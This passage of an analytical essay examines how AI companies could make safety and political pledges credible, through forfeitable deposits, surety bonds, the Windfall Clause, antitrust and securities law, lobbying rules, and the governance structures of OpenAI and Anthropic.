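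2. The agreement names the event that forfeits the deposit, such as the release of a model that failed a particular test.
3. An independent panel decides, within a fixed time, whether the event has happened.
4. If it has, the bank pays the money to a named recipient. If it hasn't happened by an agreed date, the bank returns the deposit with interest.

The recipient shouldn't choose the panel, because the recipient would gain from a finding against the company. A charity that the company already supports is a poor recipient, since the company might have given it the money anyway.

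A surety bond serves a similar purpose without tying up the full sum. The company pays a yearly fee to an insurer or similar firm, called a surety, which promises to pay if the company breaks its promise and can then recover the money from the company. The surety has a strong reason to investigate the company first. If the surety published its fee, outsiders would get an estimate of the company's reliability from a firm with money at stake.

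To deter a company that cares only about money, the expected penalty must be at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise:

*p*(*F* + *R*) ≥ *G*,

where *p* is the chance that the company is caught and penalized, *F* is the deposit, *R* is the reputational loss and *G* is the gain. If *G* is $500 million, *p* is 0.5 and *R* is $100 million, then *F* must be at least 500/0.5 − 100, or $900 million. The deposit has to be larger than the gain because the company has an even chance of getting away with it.

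| Chance of being caught and penalized | Deposit needed ($ millions) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 456 |
| 0.5 | 900 |
| 0.25 | 1,900 |
| 0.1 | 4,900 |

If outside evaluators with the same access as employees raised the chance of detecting a broken promise from 0.5 to 0.9, a company could nearly halve its deposit and be just as credible.

A company that kept its promise could still lose its deposit if the panel made a mistake. If *q* is the chance of that, breaking the promise adds only *p* − *q* to the company's risk of losing the deposit, so the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)(*F* + *R*) ≥ *G*. With a *q* of 0.02, the $900 million deposit would have to rise to about $942 million. An honest company would then face an expected loss of about $21 million from false findings, and would accept the arrangement only if being trusted were worth more than that.

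Large AI companies could afford such deposits. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's funds on hand at $131 billion, so a $900 million deposit would be about 0.7% of them. If the deposit earned 4% interest and the company could have earned 12% by investing the money in its business, the deposit would cost it $72 million a year. The harder problem is that the temptation to break the promise can grow, as it did in the earlier example of a pledge to delay an unsafe model. The agreement could therefore require the company to add to its deposit as its revenue grew.

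Coal mining is the best-known working precedent. Under a 1977 federal law, a US coal company must post a bond before it can open a surface mine. The bond must cover what the government would pay to restore the land if the company didn't. Regulators return the money in stages as the company refills the pit and replants the land, and they hold some of it for at least five more years to see whether the plants survive. Regulators can inspect restored land fairly easily, but they would find it much harder to tell whether an AI developer had tested a model honestly.

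Mining also shows how such a system can fail. Some states let large coal companies "self-bond", which meant promising to pay without setting money aside. Several of the biggest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with well over $1 billion in self-bonds, just when states might have needed the money. Companies did post federal bonds for oil and gas wells, but the bonds were too small. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office found that they averaged about $2,100 per well, while cleaning one up cost $20,000 or more.

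Bonds of a sensible size seem to change behavior. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers post bonds or similar guarantees. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially. They also gave up some production, most of which moved to larger firms with better records. An AI bond could have both effects, so a large company that asked for one might also be hoping it would drive out some competitors.

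Other companies have voluntarily accepted automatic penalties. The Italian energy company Enel issued bonds whose interest rate would rise by a quarter of a percentage point if it missed a target for cutting emissions. It missed its 2023 target and had to pay the higher rate. An AI developer could borrow on similar terms. On $10 billion of debt, though, the penalty would be only $25 million a year, and the lenders would profit from the broken promise.

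No AI company appears to have posted a deposit that it would lose by breaking a safety or policy promise. The legal rule against punitive payments is an obstacle, since a charity named as recipient wouldn't lose $900 million if a developer released a model too early. A law could get around this by requiring the bond, as in mining. The company might also get around it by giving the money to an irrevocable trust, which would return it only if the company kept its promise. A court might treat that as a conditional gift instead of a penalty, but a company couldn't be sure.

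A deposit can discourage a dangerous act but couldn't pay for the damage from a disaster. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that even the whole insurance industry might not have "sufficient capacity" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A surety could still offer a bond, because it can lose no more than the bond's amount.

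### The Windfall Clause

Some proposed contracts concern money instead of safety. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. They defined such profits as a share of world economic output, giving 1% as an example.

Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year, and a clause takes nothing from a company's first $120 billion of annual profit, 1% of the next $1,080 billion and 20% of anything above $1.2 trillion. A company that made $1.5 trillion would owe $70.8 billion, or about 5% of its profit. Google's parent company, which made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025, would have owed about $120 million. Anthropic is far below the $120 billion threshold, since Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion.

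The initial cost is deliberately low because companies may agree to share a fortune before any of them knows who will make it, whereas the eventual winner would be reluctant. But the low cost makes signing weak evidence of sincerity. If a company sees a 1% chance of earning $1.5 trillion in some future year, its expected payment for that year is only about $700 million.

The clause would be hardest to enforce when it mattered most. A company could move profits to a subsidiary that hadn't signed, and one with profits above 1% of world output could outspend almost anyone who sued it. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that Delaware law, which governs most large US companies, would let directors sign such a clause, since companies may make reasonable charitable gifts and the goodwill could benefit the company. That answers the objection that shareholders could block the clause, but the company and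 the recipients might still agree to weaken it later.

OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which capped its investors' returns and would have given anything above the cap to its nonprofit, but it dropped the cap in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, investors now hold ordinary shares, and the nonprofit received a 26% stake, plus a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The nonprofit may do better under the new structure if OpenAI is moderately successful, but investors will keep much more if its profits become enormous. No major AI company appears to have signed the Windfall Clause itself.

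### Contracts between rivals to slow down

A slowdown contract between competitors would solve several of these problems. Each company's promise would be consideration for the other's, and each would have the right to sue. Each would watch the other closely, making a breach more likely to be caught. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each deposited $900 million and agreed to wait 60 days before using a new model to build its successor. If either broke the agreement, the other would get its deposit. They would need a neutral panel to judge alleged breaches, because each would profit from accusing the other. They could agree to cancel the contract if a third company began to overtake them.

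Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to slowdown agreements between competitors. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a good purpose is not a general defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Courts also won't enforce an illegal contract, so a company that broke an unlawful slowdown agreement could keep its profits. Customers could sue everyone involved in the agreement for three times their losses.

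Suspicion is reasonable because companies have used joint projects to delay useful technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main US carmakers, alleging that their joint program on pollution controls was really an agreement not to compete in developing them. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing.

In September 2026, six days after Amodei called for slower progress, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the owner of Grok. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own but say an agreement to do so makes their subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement that AI company employees signed. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the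 complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies agreed on something. "Dario is right" contains no date, limit or obligation, so it would be hard for Musk to break and hard for a court to treat as an agreement. A more definite promise to rivals would make a company more credible but also expose it to more legal risk.

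Two U.S. senators, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff, had already proposed an exemption. Their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would allow companies to share information about serious AI security risks, including weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control and AI that dangerously improves itself. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI, provided that reducing those risks was their "exclusive purpose". They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before acting and, if sued, prove that they had acted in good faith and for that purpose alone.

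*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, presents the bill as a defense against Chinese espionage, but the bill's text would clearly also cover a slowdown. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, protected the exchange of information to coordinate such delays, and the Senate bill also protects agreements. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists Google among the bill's supporters, so Google's position on this question is on record.

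The bill would permit slowdown contracts without making them credible. Companies would have to give notice but wouldn't need approval, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk. The agreements wouldn't need an end date. The government would have to keep the notices secret, so outsiders might never learn what the companies had promised each other or whether they had kept their promises. Some secrecy makes sense because a notice might describe a security flaw, but the government could still publish the companies' names, the length of the delay and the outcome.

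Members of the Trump administration have attacked the companies' requests. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Amodei had said he wanted a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*.

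Ferguson's inference is weak because a company that wants everybody to slow down, but doubts that Congress will require it, has good reason to ask for both, and so does a company that wants a cartel. The terms a company would accept are better evidence of its motives. One that cares about safety should be willing to accept public notices, an end date and a rule against using the agreement to keep newcomers out, while a would-be cartel would resist all three.

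It is also unclear how much of an exemption the companies need. An article in Just Security argues that legal uncertainty discourages useful cooperation and that the bill would fix this. But *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the antitrust lawyer Miller, finds more room for joint safety work under existing law than the debate suggests. Both can be right, because sharing safety test results is much less legally risky than agreeing to delay a product. Antitrust law is therefore a poor excuse for a company that fails to share its results.

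### When a false promise breaks the law

A plaintiff suing for breach of contract has to prove that the company broke its promise, so contract law is mainly a test of reliability. Fraud law is mainly a test of sincerity, because the plaintiff generally has to show that the company never meant to keep its promise. A company that sincerely pledges to delay unsafe models, then changes its mind when a rival catches up, hasn't committed fraud.

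Consumer protection law is somewhat broader. The FTC can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if the company didn't intend to deceive. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the order. An AI company that falsely advertised a safety test could also face an order, then penalties for violating it. A false claim to support regulation would be harder to pursue, because few people choose a chatbot based on its maker's lobbying.

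California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how a large developer follows its published safety framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general can also seek penalties if a large developer doesn't follow its own framework, which in effect makes a voluntary policy enforceable. But a developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a company that no longer wants to keep a promise can rewrite it first.

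The penalty is also small, at no more than $1 million per violation. With an even chance of being caught and a reputational loss of $100 million, one such fine would raise the expected penalty from $50 million to $50.5 million. That penalty wouldn't deter a company that stood to gain $500 million. The law may still help, because an official finding that a company lied could greatly increase the damage to its reputation.

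Once a company sells shares to the public, false statements can cost it far more. Investors can sue over a material false statement in an S-1, the registration document for a share offering, and generally don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. For later statements, they must prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. These rules already covered Google, Meta and Microsoft, and began to apply fully to Anthropic when it offered its shares in November 2026. OpenAI, which is still private, can also be liable for deceiving its investors.

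How much a company risks depends heavily on its wording:

| Wording | Legal exposure |
|---|---|
| "We are committed to safety" | Usually none. Courts call this puffery, praise too vague for anyone to rely on |
| "We believe our safeguards are adequate" | Some, if the company didn't believe it or hid facts that undermined it |
| "Our models could cause serious harm" | Little, unless the harm has already happened |
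| "We ran this test on this model before release" | High, because the statement is either true or false |

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) contains both vague and specific claims. It describes the company's legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI "safety and responsibility", which is close to puffery. It also specifies which directors an independent trust can elect, which would be a serious problem for Anthropic if it were false. Elsewhere, Anthropic describes how it is "meeting and working towards our voluntary commitments", which would be true if it had met half of them and was still working on the rest.

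Warnings mostly protect the company that makes them. A company has legal reasons to list every danger it can think of, so a long list is weak evidence that it takes safety seriously. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's S-1 devotes 93 pages to risks, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing. Anthropic warned that its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place.

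A warning can mislead if the company describes something that has already happened as merely possible. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for pointing them to general warnings about security problems after Google had privately discovered one. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. This kind of liability may help explain why Anthropic went beyond a general warning about AI that speeds up AI research and said in its amended securities filing that it had met its threshold.

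Observers can compare what a company tells investors with what it tells everyone else. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's S-1 to mean that the company would admit outside evaluators but otherwise slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. The first point is consistent with Amodei's September essay. The second explains why a long wait between models would put Anthropic at a disadvantage. It also makes the 14-day wait Anthropic announced in November look a little more meaningful, since the company adopted it alone.

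Securities law protects investors, so it works best when a false safety claim costs them money. After an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 people in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's claims about its safety record and won a $265 million settlement. If an AI company secretly broke a promise to delay a model and its share price rose as a result, shareholders would have little to sue over.

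### Which policy pledges a company could bind

Many of these promises are about politics, such as supporting a bill or staying out of elections. The First Amendment protects the right to speak and to petition the government, which limits what the law can do about them. A company that tells the public it supports a bill while privately lobbying against it has usually broken no law.

A company's claims about its own conduct get less legal protection than its statements about policy. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court held that Nike's public defense of conditions in its suppliers' factories was commercial speech, so a consumer could sue if it was false. By the same reasoning, an AI company might be sued in California for falsely saying "we test every model for biological risks", but it would not be open to such a suit for saying "Congress should require such tests".

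The government also generally cannot require a company to give up its right to lobby in return for a license or contract. Private parties have more freedom to agree to such limits, and people often agree to stay silent as part of a legal settlement. But courts can refuse to enforce these agreements when the public has a strong interest in hearing what someone would say, and legislators need to hear from companies that know of a flaw in a bill. Courts have also long distrusted contracts to lobby. In *Trist v. Child* (1874), the Supreme Court refused to enforce one that promised a lobbyist a share of the money he obtained from Congress.

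| Pledge | Could a private contract bind it? |
|---|---|
| Follow a proposed safety law before it passes | Yes |
| Pay what a proposed tax would cost | Yes, to a charity or trust |
| Publish lobbying positions and draft amendments | Yes |
| Give nothing to super PACs for four years | Probably |
| Never lobby against a particular bill | Doubtful |
| Lobby for a particular bill | Doubtful; a judge is unlikely to order a company to speak |
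| Slow down if rivals do | Only if antitrust law allows it |

An agreement can make political spending costly without banning it. In the 2012 Massachusetts Senate race, Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren wanted to keep outside groups' ads off the air, so they agreed that if a group ran an ad to help one of them, that candidate would give half the ad's cost to a charity chosen by the other. Brown paid when groups ran small ads on his behalf, and most groups stayed away. AI companies could make a similar agreement about super PACs.

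AI companies also don't need an antitrust exemption to campaign together for a law. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that antitrust law doesn't prohibit competitors from jointly petitioning the government, even for a law that would harm other competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could therefore campaign together for a mandatory waiting period.

A company that wants its support for a bill to be credible could avoid most of these difficulties by promising to follow the bill's rules whether or not it passes. It could sign a contract with an independent trust, back the contract with a deposit, and let its lobbyists say whatever they liked. The company would then bear most of the cost of the rules either way, so it would gain little by defeating the bill. It would also have a good reason to want the bill to pass, since its competitors would then have to follow the same rules.

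## Charters, trusts and public benefit corporations

A contract can cover only the situations its drafters foresaw. To prepare for others, a company can write a public purpose into its charter or give people with no financial stake power over its board. These arrangements work only if the people who hold the power use it.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic both have this status. Anthropic states in its prospectus that Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its charter's purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

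The duty to balance requires directors to consider certain interests but leaves the decision to them. Suppose delaying a model would cost shareholders $2 billion and slightly reduce the risk of a disaster. The directors could delay it for safety, or release it and argue that the profits would pay for more safety research. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites experts who say Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when pursuing that benefit becomes costly.

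Public benefit corporation status does more to permit responsible decisions than to require them. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought the company was worth that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price. The board of an AI developer with this status could likewise reject a generous offer from a buyer who planned to abandon safety tests, but it would also be free to accept.

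Under Delaware law, only shareholders who own enough of the company can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they may prefer higher profits to more caution. People harmed by a model can't enforce it, much as Los Angeles residents couldn't enforce the hiring promises in *Martinez v. Socoma*.

A company can adopt or give up public benefit status. The software developer Veeva Systems went public as a conventional company in 2013 and became a public benefit corporation in 2021. xAI was a public benefit corporation but gave up the status. An observer should therefore check a company's current charter and who has the votes to amend it.

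Becoming a public benefit corporation is weak evidence of sincerity, since an insincere company could adopt the status and still put profit first. The status might have some financial cost. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's structure could lead some investors to discount its shares. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the offering, a 1% discount would be worth $15 billion. But the status also gives managers freedom from shareholders, which an insincere manager would enjoy as much as a sincere one.

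### OpenAI's board and foundation

OpenAI's 2018 Charter promises that the company will stop competing with a rival that is close to building artificial general intelligence and assist it instead. OpenAI could lose the lead in the industry by keeping this promise. But someone has to judge whether a rival is close enough, and OpenAI's leaders would have a strong motive to say it isn't. Assisting the rival would also require an agreement between competitors, which antitrust law might prevent.

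The best-known test of the nonprofit board's control over OpenAI came on November 17, 2023, when the board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors objected. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

The board had the legal power to fire Altman, but it couldn't make employees stay or investors keep supporting the company. A board might still be able to stop a dangerous model. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, and employees might have reacted differently if the directors had shown them a failed safety test. OpenAI's staff later used similar pressure against Brockman's political donations, so their influence can work for or against caution.

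In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. The agreement also gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee the power to halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

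In practice, a decision about a risky model has several stages:

1. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends safeguards.
2. Altman, or someone designated in his place, decides whether it is safe enough to release.
3. The Safety and Security Committee can require changes or stop the release.
4. If the company's directors resist, the foundation can replace them.

This arrangement is stronger than the AGI clause that OpenAI and Microsoft removed from their contract. Those two companies could profit by dropping the clause, whereas California's attorney general gets no share of OpenAI's profits. But the arrangement works only if the attorney general finds out about a breach and is willing to act on it.

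The foundation has a financial reason to hesitate before halting a release. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake that would be worth about $260 billion if the company were valued at $1 trillion. If halting a release reduced that valuation by 2%, the foundation would lose about $5.2 billion that it could otherwise spend on charity. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", although she considers the agreement stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants.

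OpenAI has partly addressed this conflict. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, can observe the company's board meetings but can't vote.

Aprill also points out that OpenAI doesn't have to publish much about its governance, so outsiders can't easily tell how well it works. The committee could help by reporting how many models it reviewed each year, how many it delayed and how often it overruled Altman. It could also publish a reply to the safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October, since they addressed their open letter to OpenAI's safety committees.

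### Anthropic's shares and its trust

Anthropic began trading on the stock market on November 19, 2026, with five classes of common stock. The table draws on the company's prospectus and on *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
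| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of three directors | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

The founders' voting power is much larger than their financial stake. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the seven founders together own about 10%. If a decision reduced Anthropic's value by $150 billion, they would bear about $15 billion of the loss and other owners $135 billion. The founders would therefore lose less money by putting safety before profit, or by making a bad decision, than if their stake matched their voting power.

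Founder control protects whatever the founders want, including a decision to drop an earlier promise, so it doesn't bind them to their promises. Founders would want 50.1% of the votes whether or not they were sincere. If a majority of the founders can't agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. They lose their 50.1% share after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

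The trust is better evidence of sincerity, because an insincere founder would have little reason to give outsiders power over most of the board. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the arrangement is meant to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company. The trustees choose their own successors. The trust's power to choose directors originally grew in stages, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained.

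The trustees don't approve models. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies them authority over daily management or strategy. A few days before Anthropic published the prospectus, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, said the trust could block important decisions. Both descriptions can be right if the trust blocks decisions through the directors it chooses.

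Suppose Anthropic's chief executive wants to release a model that the trustees consider dangerous. The trustees can ask the four directors they elected to vote against it. If those directors refuse, the trust can freely replace all but one. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one "designated" seat, or its removal of that director without cause, and put the decision to an employee vote.

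Without that seat, the trust could count on three directors, against three chosen by the founders. The trust's majority in a serious dispute could therefore depend on Anthropic's employees, which is consistent with Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, also sits on the nominating committee. Anthropic can put her there because stock exchange rules exempt it from having an independent committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL.

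Employees might support the trust, since many joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety. But many also own shares, and OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023.

The trust has also been slow to use the power it has. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that in early October 2026 one of the trust's four board seats was empty because the trust hadn't replaced a director who resigned in May. The board was therefore evenly divided between the trust's choices and other directors, and the trust lacked the majority it would have had with the seat filled. Anthropic's charter at the time generally let the chief executive break a tie.

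One of the trust's five seats was also empty in late October. The four trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They could hire technical advisers, but they would still need to recognize when a safety question was serious enough to risk a fight with the founders.

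Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The founders helped choose the original trustees, which could preserve the company's mission or make the trustees less independent.

### Who can change or enforce the trust

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised a more basic objection. It quoted lawyers who said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this a "failsafe" against the trustees' actions, but it could let shareholders remove careful trustees as well as protect the company from reckless ones.

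The seriousness of this objection depends on the size of the majority. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's charter set it at 85% of the voting power from November 2025. If the same threshold applied to general votes today, the founders could block any change with their 50.1%. To make a change, they would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the votes that public shareholders hold. So the founders couldn't weaken the trust alone, but they might be able to with the support of most investors.

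Anthropic has changed its charter since then. By October 2026, loops found nothing in it that let shareholders overrule the trust. Converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stock. But loops suspected that the trust agreement, which was still secret, contained a way to dissolve the trust. Anthropic filed that agreement with its prospectus later that month, so observers can now check whether it lets others change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

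The right to enforce the trust agreement is also limited. The lawyers wrote in 2023 that the company could enforce it, as could groups of shareholders who had owned enough stock for long enough. They didn't mention the public, although the trust exists for its benefit. If the trustees stopped doing their job, the company and those shareholders might not want to enforce the agreement.

Anthropic has planned for the structure to outlast its founders. Once the founders' special share is gone, directors will serve three-year terms, and only about a third will face election each year. A hostile buyer would need several years to replace the shareholder-elected directors, and the trust would still choose the majority. Even if someone else obtained the trust's special share, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

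### Investors and suppliers of computing power

Some critics argue that frontier AI costs so much to develop that no corporate structure can make a company keep its safeguards once they become expensive. A developer needs vast amounts of computing power, and the companies that supply it expect a profit. If the developer holds back a valuable model, suppliers and investors can support a less cautious rival, and the developer's researchers can move there too.

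Anthropic's finances give the argument some support. Its amended filing showed $895.4 billion in commitments to pay for computing power, compared with revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. That figure overstates the burden if sales keep growing quickly, but Anthropic needs that growth to pay its bills.

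Anthropic's suppliers are also its lenders and shareholders. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes several of the contracts. Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. The chipmaker Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but those issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" carry 13%. On the full amount, the higher rate would raise the first year's interest from about $3.9 billion to $5.7 billion.

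Google's funding terms could make a safety delay cost Anthropic more than the lost sales. Suppose a delay costs Anthropic $850 million in sales, or 5% of a quarter's revenue. If the delay also makes Anthropic miss a revenue target on which $10 billion of funding depends, the company has to find that money elsewhere, perhaps on worse terms. Outsiders can't calculate how long a delay would make Anthropic miss a target, because the company blacked out the targets in the published contract.

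The best reply is that Anthropic designed its structure with this pressure in mind. Amazon and Google hold mainly nonvoting stock, and Amazon has agreed to limit its stake to 12%. Issuing more shares can't reduce the founders' 50.1%. Suppliers that abandoned Anthropic would also lose an enormous customer and damage their own investments. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the offering, nearly two years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

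Anthropic's conduct supports this reply to some extent. It kept its limits on military use when the Pentagon threatened its business, and it announced a training delay of at least six weeks 11 days after its shares began trading. Investors don't always punish companies for concentrating control. Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that US technology companies that went public since 1980 with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years. Those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The difference doesn't prove that multiple share classes improve performance, since successful founders may find it easier to demand them.

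Anthropic's structure protects it better from shareholders, who can't outvote the founders, than from the suppliers it depends on for chips. The six-week delay doesn't show what Anthropic would do if safety required a delay of a year and a missed funding target. Until Anthropic faces such a test, an observer can reasonably expect the structure to help it keep moderately expensive promises, but should be much less confident about promises that threaten its survival.

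### Charter rules for lobbying and political spending

None of the powers described above specifically restrains lobbying or election spending. OpenAI's safety committee has authority over safety procedures and model releases. Anthropic's trust chooses directors but doesn't set strategy. The duty to balance profit and public benefit could in principle cover lobbying, but directors could argue that almost any position on a bill served humanity.

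A company could adopt stricter rules on its own lobbying through its charter or board. It would have more freedom to set those rules than the government would, and it wouldn't need a court to enforce a contract against political speech.

A simple rule would require a board committee to approve the company's position on every major AI bill. This would make it harder for executives to disown their lobbyists' work, as Amodei did with Anthropic's draft federal bill. If the board's safety and risk committee had approved that draft, Anthropic would have had to defend it or admit that its directors had made a mistake.

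Bills can change within days, so a board couldn't approve every new sentence, but it could set limits in advance. For example, it could let lobbyists negotiate over deadlines and paperwork but require them to get approval before asking for lower penalties, weaker audits or wider federal preemption. Board approval wouldn't help much if the directors shared the executives' interests, so somebody outside the company should also see the results.

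A published lobbying report would provide that check. Each quarter, the company could publish:

- every AI bill on which it lobbied, and whether it supported, opposed or wanted to amend it
- the exact wording of the amendments it requested
- the positions of its trade associations, and what it paid them
- its gifts to political groups and any restrictions on those gifts
- an explanation of each conflict with its public statements

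Such a report would fill the biggest gap in federal lobbying disclosures, which don't show which side a company took. If negotiations were still under way, the company could wait until after the vote to publish the details.

There is a precedent in climate policy, where shareholders have pressed companies to publish reviews of whether their lobbying, and that of their trade associations, matches the companies' stated goals. AI companies could adopt InfluenceMap's practice of scoring a company separately from its trade associations.

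Shareholders may find it harder to force such reviews on AI companies. At Anthropic, a proposal backed by 80% of the public's votes would receive only about 40% of the total if the founders opposed it. The founders could also support it, and either choice would be informative. At OpenAI, the foundation could have its directors order a review without asking outside investors. A company that wrote its own review could leave out the worst conflicts, so either company could let an outside auditor compare the published report with internal emails and lobbying instructions.

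The rules could also forbid the company to fund groups that oppose its stated positions. A ban would be checkable only if it had a precise trigger, such as a group's public opposition to a bill the company had endorsed. The company would then have a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to change the group's position or stop funding it. A large company can leave an association over policy, as Apple did when it left the US Chamber of Commerce in 2009.

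The ban should cover all payments to the group, because a gift restricted to education work could still free the group's own money for a campaign against the bill. Even then, it wouldn't cover executives' personal donations, such as Brockman's, unless the executives also agreed to follow it. It might also discourage companies from endorsing bills, since an endorsement would limit which groups they could fund. To prevent that, the board could require the company to take a public position on any bill it lobbies on.

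All these rules would be weak if executives could cancel them before an important vote. An outside body, such as Anthropic's trust or a state attorney general, could have a veto over amendments. The veto should also cover changes to definitions, because redefining "major AI bill" could make the rules mostly ineffective.

A company that considered a permanent veto too rigid could instead require a year's notice of any change. The company in the earlier example would then still have been bound by its January safety pledge when it wanted to break it in November. The same delay would stop a company that promised in January to stay out of elections from funding a super PAC that autumn.

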